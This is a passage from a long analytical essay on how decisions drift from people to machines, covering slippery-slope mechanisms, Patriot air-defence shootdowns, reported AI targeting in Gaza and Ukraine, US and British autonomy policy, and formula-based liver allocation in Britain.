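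Volokh thinks vague warnings about slippery slopes deserve their bad reputation. He asks people to name the mechanism that leads from A to B, so that others can check whether it is present.

One such mechanism is cost. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to install street cameras. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want only plain cameras, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent storage. In each of the last two groups, 30% think cameras cost too much to install.

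| Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Install cameras with face recognition and storage at once | 42% |
| Install plain cameras | 56% |
| Add face recognition and storage to the plain cameras, at no extra cost | 60% |

The city would reject the full system if it had to decide all at once, but it accepts the same system in two steps, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the voters who objected only to the price have no reason to vote against the second step. Those who wanted plain cameras have therefore helped to bring about the full system, the outcome they most opposed.

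Installing a machine to give advice can make it cheaper to let a machine decide later. Most of the expense of a diagnostic program may be in connecting it to the scanners and patient records. After that, letting it act alone might require only a change of settings, as it does with the bedside defibrillator.

Volokh also describes slippery slopes that arise because people judge a proposal against the alternatives. In one experiment, half the participants thought a mid-priced camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive model, participants preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a program that issues some reports on its own may look extreme beside one that only gives advice, but moderate beside one that also prescribes treatment.

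People may also ignore a change because it seems too small to be worth their time, or credit a new policy with an improvement that had another cause. If a hospital buys better scanners and a diagnostic program in the same year, the program may get credit for improvements that came from the scanners. Volokh adds that the people who pushed for a policy often help to evaluate it and want it to look successful.

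Finally, the first step can change who has influence over the second. A hospital that relies on a program will employ fewer doctors who might object to expanding the program's role, and the developer will have more money to argue for the expansion.

Volokh's examples are mostly hypothetical, and he says the subject needs empirical research. His list of mechanisms helps people identify a possible slippery slope, but not estimate how likely one step is to lead to the next. Some of the mechanisms are easy to check at a particular hospital, where managers can find out what it would cost to let the program act alone and who will evaluate the results.

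Refusing the first step also leads to more errors. In the example, there would be 670 errors without it and 480 with it, and even the disappointing final arrangement has only 580. Volokh uses the term "slippery-slope inefficiency" for cases where people reject a good first step because they do not trust others to stop there. He suggests that opponents of B insist on a sound method of evaluation while A is still under debate, when they have more bargaining power. The hospital's doctors could agree to the first handover on condition that the program gets the unusual cases only if its error rate on them falls below 20%, whatever their own rate is by then.

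### Telling drift from justified trust

Defenders of gradual delegation reply that this is how people learn what is safe. A junior doctor treats patients under close supervision at first and alone later, and nobody calls that a slippery slope. People who would have rejected the final arrangement at the start may have been wrong, because they lacked evidence they now have. Volokh agrees that experience with a policy can change people's minds for good reasons.

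Some machines perform well enough to justify considerable trust. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which AI systems searched software for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and 18 previously unknown ones in real software. Ghanem still warns against treating full autonomy as the natural end point when "each step looks like a modest extension of the last".

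The defenders are right when the new evidence is about the machine, but in the hospital example the doctors changed more than the program did. It can still be correct to compare the program with less skilled doctors, for instance if experienced doctors are retiring and the hospital cannot replace them. But a hospital that caused the decline in skills, and could reverse it, should compare the program with doctors who regularly practice those skills.

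Several observations would help to distinguish the two situations:

| What to examine | Points to justified trust | Points to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on unusual cases | The machine's has fallen | The staff's has risen |
| The standard for the next step | Managers set it before seeing the results | Managers relaxed it after seeing the results |
| Unexpected failures | Some lead to a pause or a step back | Staff keep explaining them away |
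| Work without the machine | Staff do it regularly and record the results | Nobody has tried it recently |

No single row is conclusive. Managers may relax a standard because it was unreasonably strict, and a good machine may give them no reason to pause. Small numbers also make differences hard to interpret. A clinic with 20 unusual cases a year would expect four errors from doctors who have kept in practice and nine from doctors who haven't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

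Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether a check still works independently of the machine. His method is meant for software, where related AI models may write the code and also test it, but it applies to human reviewers as well. It compares the errors that get past a check with the number one would expect if the machine and the checker failed independently:

ρ = share of cases with an undetected error / (machine's error rate × checker's miss rate on planted errors)

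Suppose a program errs in 4% of cases and reviewers miss 25% of planted errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of cases should contain an undetected error. If an audit finds 2%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, ρ, is 2, so reviewers miss the program's own errors twice as often as planted ones. A rise in ρ over the years would suggest that reviewers are coming to share the program's blind spots, but it could also mean that the planted errors have become too easy to spot.

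A program's good record also supports some extensions of its authority better than others. Ghanem would judge each action by how serious and reversible its consequences are, how quickly someone has to act, how easily others can verify the result, and whether an adversary might interfere. A good record on decisions a doctor can correct the next morning does not by itself justify giving the program authority over decisions that nobody can undo.

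Bosch and colleagues argue that authority should match the safeguards around it. If so, a hospital is drifting when it gives the program more authority while its doctors get less practice, even if the overall error rate still looks good. To detect this drift, the hospital has to record how well its doctors perform before the first handover.

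## How human control over lethal force has narrowed

Armed forces seldom have a record of how well people made decisions before machines took over, whereas a hospital can measure its doctors' performance before handing over any cases. Wars are irregular, governments keep much of the evidence secret, and an army may never learn whether it killed the person it was looking for. The general direction is still fairly clear, as armies first used machines to shoot down missiles and aircraft, then to suggest whom to attack, and most recently, according to Ukrainian investigators, to choose a drone's target.

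### Air defence and the Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it. Switching modes therefore shifts the launch decision between the operator and the system, much as switching modes on the bedside defibrillator shifts the decision there.

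On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They received no identification signal from the jet and had no direct link to their headquarters. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

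Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how this happened. After the first accident, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, a commander ordered the launchers brought to readiness. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire.

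The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units also wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which amounts to about 0.005% of sorties but, on these figures, two of the 11 targets they engaged. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low rate of misclassification can account for a large share of the shots. The board found that the crews worked in a largely automatic way, which would suit a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control.

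John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army since its early years, helped investigate the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames the army for automating the system's functions without working out what was left for the operators to do or how to train them for it, and for encouraging them to trust the system uncritically. Testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft, but nobody had fixed the problem or taught crews to allow for it. Hawley concludes that a person at the console provides little protection without the expertise to question what it shows. That expertise takes long practice with difficult cases, and the army mostly gave its crews drills.

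In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems and several mistaken shootdowns, including the US Navy's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. They found that operators often did not understand how the system selected targets, could not see enough of the wider situation, and had too little time to question its output. The operators' formal role had shrunk to supervising a process they could hardly assess. Like Bode and Huelss, Bode and Watts regard this arrangement as a precedent for other weapons. Diplomats, however, tend to treat air defence as an accepted technology, separate from the autonomous weapons they are debating.

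Their cases cannot show how often such systems fail, because they picked accidents. The case for automation is also unusually strong in air defence. A missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds, and the target is a machine that will kill people if nobody stops it. The precedent becomes more worrying when armies apply the same level of control to attacks on people, where there is usually more time and a mistake is harder to notice.

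### Software that lists people to attack

The best-known such case is Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza, though the facts are disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation, *'Lavender'*, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on Gaza's residents, rated how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

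The officers said the army started relying on the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the program right about 90% of the time. One officer, who described himself as a stamp of approval, said that from then on he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. More recently, Outlook India (2026) reports the same general position, that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

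Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outside researcher has tested the program. But six people gave him overlapping accounts of how they worked, and the denial does not contradict all of them. A program that is officially a database can still serve as a target list if the people using it have stopped checking the names. The two sides mostly disagree about what analysts did with the output, and the army's records of review times and rejected names could do much to settle that.

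If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed had little or no connection to an armed group. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not the number killed by mistake. The check the officers described would have caught very few of these errors. It could detect when the program had mistaken a woman for a man, but not when it had listed a male civilian because his phone use or contacts resembled a fighter's.

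The sample check also resembles the first stage of the pilots in Utah, except that the army apparently went ahead with a program it knew was wrong one time in ten. That rate is an average, and it matters who was wrongly flagged. Abraham's sources said the program sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, who communicate in ways similar to militants. A 90% match with analysts' judgements means 90% accuracy only if the analysts were right.

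As its users described it, Lavender was a decision-support system under most definitions, because it did not fire weapons and a person approved each strike. But 20 seconds per case is the same time the overloaded reviewers had in the earlier example, and people in Holbrook's experiments deferred to a machine even when they had no reason to hurry. In effect, the program now decided who belonged on the list, though an officer still gave the approval.

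### Drones that choose what to hit

For most of the war in Ukraine, both armies have used machine vision in drones only at the end of an attack. The pilot picks a target on a screen and the drone locks on to it, so it can finish the flight even if the radio link fails. Ukraine's defence ministry says its newer interceptor drones work in the same way, with the operator selecting an incoming aircraft and giving the order before the drone carries out the interception.

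The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, which looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry and can attack what it finds. Russia may use its Lancet drones in a similar way, but outsiders do not know how much a person is involved.

The first deaths from drones of this kind may have come in a Ukrainian test two years ago. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. His account is the main evidence for what the drones did on their own, and his company stands to gain from a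 reputation for effective weapons. If his account is accurate, humans chose an area and the drones attacked whoever was in it.

There is more physical evidence about a Russian strike on 6 July 2026. A small drone dived towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building nearby and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why Ukrainian officers and forensic specialists believe that no person was guiding the drone:

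- It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation and code that, the specialists said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

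They think that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that it then looked for propane tanks by itself. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas would not prove this, because a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' description of it. The New York Times's reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two drones, but not the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product, which shows what hardware the Russians used but not what it did.

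Russia has not confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if the findings hold up, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The deaths and the hardware are well established, but the claim that the drone was selecting a target when it crashed is a reasonable inference from one side's forensic work.

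The crash itself tells us less about machine targeting than the headlines suggest. The drone apparently failed to clear a building, which a human pilot might also have done, and nothing indicates that it mistook the victims for propane tanks. People had also decided to send it to a petrol station. The machine's choice, on the investigators' account, was the last and narrowest one:

| System | What people settled | What the machine settled |
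|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and whether to stop a launch | Which tracks were threats, and when to fire |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Whether to approve each strike, in about 20 seconds | Who was on the list |
| Drone that locks on at the end | Which object to hit | How to steer towards it |
| Drones near Bakhmut, as the maker described them | Which area to attack | Whom or what to hit there |
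| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, as investigators reconstruct it | Which site to attack, and what kinds of object to look for | Which object at the site to hit |

Even a narrow choice can matter, because a pilot watching the video might have seen people sheltering beside the building and turned the drone away. He might also have attacked anyway, as Russian pilots have done in other strikes on civilians, but nobody could make that choice with the drone that the investigators describe.

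### The military case

Jamming is the most immediate reason for giving drones this authority. If an enemy cuts a drone's radio link when it is 500 metres from its target and flying at 25 metres a second, the pilot can neither steer it nor call it off for the last 20 seconds. A drone that can recognise a tank may well be less likely to hit a bystander than one that flies on blindly. A fair comparison of autonomous and piloted drones therefore includes piloted drones that have lost their radio link as well as those that still have it.

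Drones do not need full autonomy to cope with jamming, however. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that find their position by recognising features such as crossroads, and can then fly home or carry on until they regain a satellite signal. A drone can do this without choosing whom to kill. Its operators could also program it to abort if it loses contact, but on a heavily jammed front they would then lose many drones and much of the drones' effect.

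Autonomous targeting may also go wrong under jamming. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility instead hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine's government blamed Russian interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering whether the drones had become disoriented and locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. This is only a theory, but an oil tank in Latvia looks much like one in Russia, and a program trained to recognise oil tanks doesn't necessarily check which country they are in.

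The second argument, speed, is strong for air defence but weaker for attacks that a commander plans in advance, when a person often has minutes or hours to look at a building. But if one army takes ten minutes to approve a strike on a moving rocket launcher and its enemy takes one minute, the slower army will lose more launchers and probably more soldiers.

Drones also keep an army's own people out of danger. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, they account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which had far fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia. A country defending itself against a larger one has a strong moral claim to weapons that make up for a shortage of soldiers. A pilot can usually fly only one drone at a time, and drones that choose their own targets would remove that limit too.

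Some people argue that autonomous weapons could also spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not kill out of fear, anger or revenge. President Trump makes a more general claim in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), writing that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Either claim could be true for a particular weapon. To establish that, an army would have to compare civilian deaths per attack with and without the weapon in similar conditions, and no army has published such a comparison.

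Officials most often argue that their adversaries will not hold back. Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". This is a good reason to prepare defences against autonomous drones, but a weaker reason to build them. A country could gain more from its enemy's restraint than from its own freedom to attack, and preparing openly makes restraint less likely on both sides. However, a government that gives up the weapons first has no guarantee that others will follow.

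### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the phrase meant human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends autonomous drones into an area after judging that only enemy vehicles are there may have satisfied the directive. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is sensible for a rule that has to cover both Patriot and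 a small drone, but it makes a violation very hard to identify.

Under the Pentagon's directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks too sudden or overwhelming for a human to respond to in time. The Pentagon therefore wrote accepted air defence practice into the rule from the start, much as Bode and Watts would expect.

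The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group and lengthening the text from 15 pages to 24, as Breaking Defense reported. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible office, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) interpreted the revision as an attempt to get such weapons into service more easily. Both descriptions can be right, since a clear approval process helps developers as well as reviewers. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is because officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

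In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not release it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The new edition describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action. It anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

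The same document also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, that forces must avoid over-reliance on its output, and that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area. A doctrine describes how forces expect to fight, and does not by itself authorise a weapon. When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself. That reply is consistent with the passage on autonomous systems, because the official was describing the present and the passage concerns the future. However, an expectation in a training document can still change what officers regard as normal.

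On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the memorandum quoted above, which orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It calls for AI systems that people can monitor and correct, and for commanders to remain accountable. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. The AI company Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum leaves suppliers less able to restrain military use of AI in this way, though an army has an obvious reason not to let a company switch off its equipment during a battle.

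The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement by 27 October, when Outlook India still described the existing directive and its standard of human judgement as American policy. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a new command to use drones and robots, which is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

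Congress may settle part of the question first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, unlike the directive, define much of what that means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

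Read literally, the supervision requirement would rule out drones that attack after losing contact, the kind armies most want. Yet the same committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. As of June, the bill had passed only the committee, and later drafts may resolve the conflict either way.

None of these definitions clearly covers a program like Lavender, which recommends targets but does not attack them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the decision about whom to attack under review, wherever in the process a program makes it. But such software also does many other things, and a review designed for missiles may be too slow for a program that developers update every week.

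### Britain's wording

Britain's 2022 policy paper uses a different phrase to much the same effect, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no weapons that operate without such involvement, did not intend to develop any, and thought no state should.

In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable, but objected that the policy's wording "could mean almost anything". The group wanted limits on how long and over what area a weapon could operate, and a requirement that users understand what would trigger an attack. An officer could check each of these before a launch. The group also noted that the policy did not specify whether machines might fire at people as well as equipment.

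In February 2026 the government began a review of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying it had to update them for the current threat. Some officials want to make human involvement in choosing targets optional. Carns said in May that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the human "when required". He said this was consistent with existing policy.

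He may be right, and that illustrates the campaigners' complaint. Someone can argue that, in the context of a jammed battlefield, the appropriate human involvement is a decision made before launch. Britain could therefore move from approving each target to approving an area without changing the wording of its policy. The lawyer Jessica Dorsey told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly forbids removing people from targeting decisions, although doing so could put considerable pressure on the law that protects civilians.

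### Objections that better accuracy may not answer

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a target profile, such as a shape or a heat pattern, but may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Civilians may arrive after the weapon is activated, or a soldier may surrender. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict all others.

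This would usefully distinguish the cases above. Patriot could still intercept missiles. The drones near Bakhmut would be illegal if they worked as their maker described, and so would a Saker Scout that searched for and attacked infantry. The ban on targeting people would not obviously cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently searching for propane tanks. Limits on where and when such weapons may operate might cover it. The existing law against attacking civilian objects may already have forbidden the attack, whether a person or the drone chose the tank.

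In *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman distinguishes between a weapon hitting its aim point and its users correctly identifying who is there. A missile can land within a metre of its aim point and destroy the wrong family's house. Better guidance does not prevent misidentification, and she argues that more data may not either, because military databases reflect earlier assumptions about who looks like an enemy. Defenders of AI targeting can reply that human analysts share these assumptions, and that an automatic check against public maps, which some targeting experts have suggested, might catch mistakes that analysts miss. Under Suchman's distinction, evidence that AI makes targeting more accurate would have to measure how often targets are correctly identified as well as how often weapons hit their aim point.

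Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, has a concern about autonomous weapons that would remain even if they identified targets perfectly. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) compare these weapons with earlier forms of systematic killing. They argue that when an organisation turns people into entries to be processed, it stops seeing them as people, and those who do the processing lose some of their moral restraint. Arkin considers a machine's lack of emotion an advantage, but it also means the machine will never refuse to shoot out of pity or doubt, as soldiers sometimes do.

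How much weight this argument deserves depends on whether pity restrains soldiers more often than anger and fear drive them to kill, and nobody has good figures for either. Artillery crews and bomber pilots have also killed without seeing their victims for more than a century. Renic and Schwarz claim that machines would make such killing faster and more routine, not that machines created the problem. The officers' descriptions of Lavender, if accurate, give that claim some support.

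Other objections concern what happens after an attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of these deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone attacks while out of contact behind enemy lines, investigators may not even be able to find out what its sensors detected.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on the basic elements of a definition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year.

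The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Anews reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

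Those states could write their own treaty, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind governments that refused to sign, possibly including those building the weapons. A text that every military power accepts would cover more of the weapons but probably restrict their users less. In two years armies will gain a good deal of experience with autonomous drones, and Bode's research suggests that their habits will influence what diplomats consider reasonable.

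The experts' latest report covers human control before and during the use of a weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that this leaves a gap for drones that lose contact, because nobody can control them during the attack. People can control such a drone only by deciding before the launch where it may fly, for how long, and what it will treat as a target.

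## How decisions move to the people who write the rules

An officer who chooses a drone's search area before launch makes a decision about people he will never see. Hospitals and insurers do something similar when they let a program rank patients or apply a cut-off. The people who set up the program choose what it aims for, which records it learns from, and how high a score must be to trigger action. Those choices settle thousands of later cases and may leave little for the staff who meet the patients to decide.

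### What a cut-off assumes

Suppose a program estimates the risk that each of 1,000 patients in a rehabilitation centre will become seriously ill if they go home now. In fact, 100 of them would. The centre could keep everyone whose estimated risk is above 5%, or only those above 20%.

| Cut-off | Patients kept | Missed cases (sent home, become seriously ill) | False alarms (kept unnecessarily) |
|---|---|---|---|
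| 5% | 360 | 10 | 270 |
| 20% | 105 | 40 | 45 |

The program and its estimates are the same in both rows. The 20% cut-off produces fewer errors, 85 instead of 280, but 30 more people become seriously ill at home. The lower cut-off prevents those 30 cases but adds 225 unnecessary stays, or 7.5 per case. It is therefore the better of the two only if a missed case is more than 7.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stay.

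If a missed case is k times as bad as a false alarm, and the program's estimates are accurate, the cut-off that does the least harm is

cut-off = 1 / (1 + k)

A 20% cut-off therefore implies that a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary stay, and a 5% cut-off implies that it is 19 times as bad. Engineers can count the errors at each cut-off, but they cannot measure k. Unnecessary stays cost money, expose patients to infections and may take beds that others need, so a high k is not necessarily more humane. But an insurer that pays for the stays has a financial reason to prefer a low k.

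### Choosing patients one at a time

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided without a formula which patients with kidney failure would receive dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. A new technique allowed patients to live for years on dialysis, but the city's centre could treat only a few of them. Doctors first excluded those they considered medically unsuitable. The committee's seven members, most of them laypeople, then chose among the rest using factors such as income, marriage, children and standing in the community, and most of the patients they turned down could expect to die.

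Shana Alexander made the committee famous in a 1962 article in *Life* magazine, although its members remained anonymous. Critics objected that the members favoured respectable people like themselves. The committee could consider anything about a candidate's life, which made it flexible, but rejected patients had no published rule to check the decision against. The members also had to live with their choices. The philosopher John Danaher sees sparing people such tragic choices as a possible benefit of giving them to machines.

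In 1972, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, which largely ended this kind of rationing in the United States. Donated organs are scarcer than dialysis machines, so someone still has to decide who gets them.

### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Until March 2018, the transplant centre that was offered a liver from a deceased British donor usually chose which patient received it, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a national ranking of patients for livers from donors who had died of a brain injury. These livers account for about three-quarters of liver transplants from deceased donors. Children and patients whose livers suddenly fail have separate, faster lists.

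The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains that the service considered giving livers to the people most likely to die without one (need), to those likely to live longest afterwards (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra time (benefit). The service chose benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in a simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

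For each donated liver, a computer calculates a score for every eligible patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*:

transplant benefit = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both numbers cover only the next five years. The liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score in the country, and that patient's doctors can accept or decline it. They cannot give it to another of their patients just because they think that patient needs it more.

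Much of that judgement now belongs to the people who set the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote to each liver transplant centre and one to a representative for child patients on the group that recommends the rules. There are seven centres, so the group has eight votes.

Some of the group's choices look purely technical but can move people up or down the list without any doctor making a decision about them. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, the group agreed to change the baseline year of registration because it produced unexpected results when statisticians updated the formula. In May 2023 the service stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although the statisticians had found that this helped to predict survival.

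### Why younger patients scored lower

The service set the five-year limit because, when it designed the scheme, it lacked good data on survival over longer periods. But most people who receive a liver survive for five years, whatever their age, so the formula gives little weight to the extra decades a 30-year-old may live.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the scores using records from 1,808 patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit. The younger and older patients had similarly severe disease. The table gives medians, so the columns do not subtract exactly:

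| Age | Predicted days alive without a transplant | Predicted days alive with one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference in scores comes from the prediction that older patients will die sooner without a transplant. If younger recipients lived 30 years after the transplant and older ones lived 12, the formula would still count only about 4.3 years for the younger group and 4.4 for the older. The predictions may also be wrong, because many patients receive a new liver before anyone can see how long they would have lived without one.

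Whether this is unfair depends on what the scheme should equalise. Attia and colleagues note that after 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. Someone who thinks every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait could call that an improvement, while others could call it a mistake because they think a 30-year-old has more to lose.

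*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell overall in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10–11% before the scheme and varied from year to year between 6% and 12% afterwards. The pandemic disrupted part of that period and other aspects of care changed too, so these figures cannot isolate the formula's effect.

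### The review of the liver scheme

The transplant service set up a review and asked patients for their views. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. It complained that people with the disease waited longer than other patients. Its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), written with other charities, asked the service to give more weight to years of life gained beyond the first five.

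The review committee presented draft recommendations in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, they included a score based on need that would also reflect quality of life, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to look up their priority score and appeal against it. The committee also found that the service had not made changes its advisers agreed on more than five years earlier. A doctor who realises she has been misjudging a type of patient can correct herself with the next one, but an error in a formula recurs until someone changes the software.

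Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the age study, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The benefit formula therefore still ranked patients at the start of 2026. By then the service had also recruited patients to its advisory groups and changed the rules so that the groups' meetings are valid only if patients are present.

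Shifting priority towards need will also leave some patients worse off. The sickest patients tend to live less long after a transplant, so some livers will probably add fewer years of life than they would have under the benefit formula. Giving more weight to long-term survival would help younger patients, but more older patients could die waiting.

The allocation of donor hearts shows how quickly a rule can change once the people who write it agree. Children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and they waited five times as long. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that in December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, the service said it would give children much higher priority from the following week. Because one rule covered every centre, nobody had to persuade each transplant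 team separately, but the old rule had also disadvantaged children at every centre.

### How Americans argued over kidneys

The United States spent about ten years redesigning its rules for allocating donated kidneys, much of it in public, as David Robinson recounts in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The old system relied heavily on waiting time. In 2007, the designers proposed ranking patients mainly by how many years of life a transplant would add.

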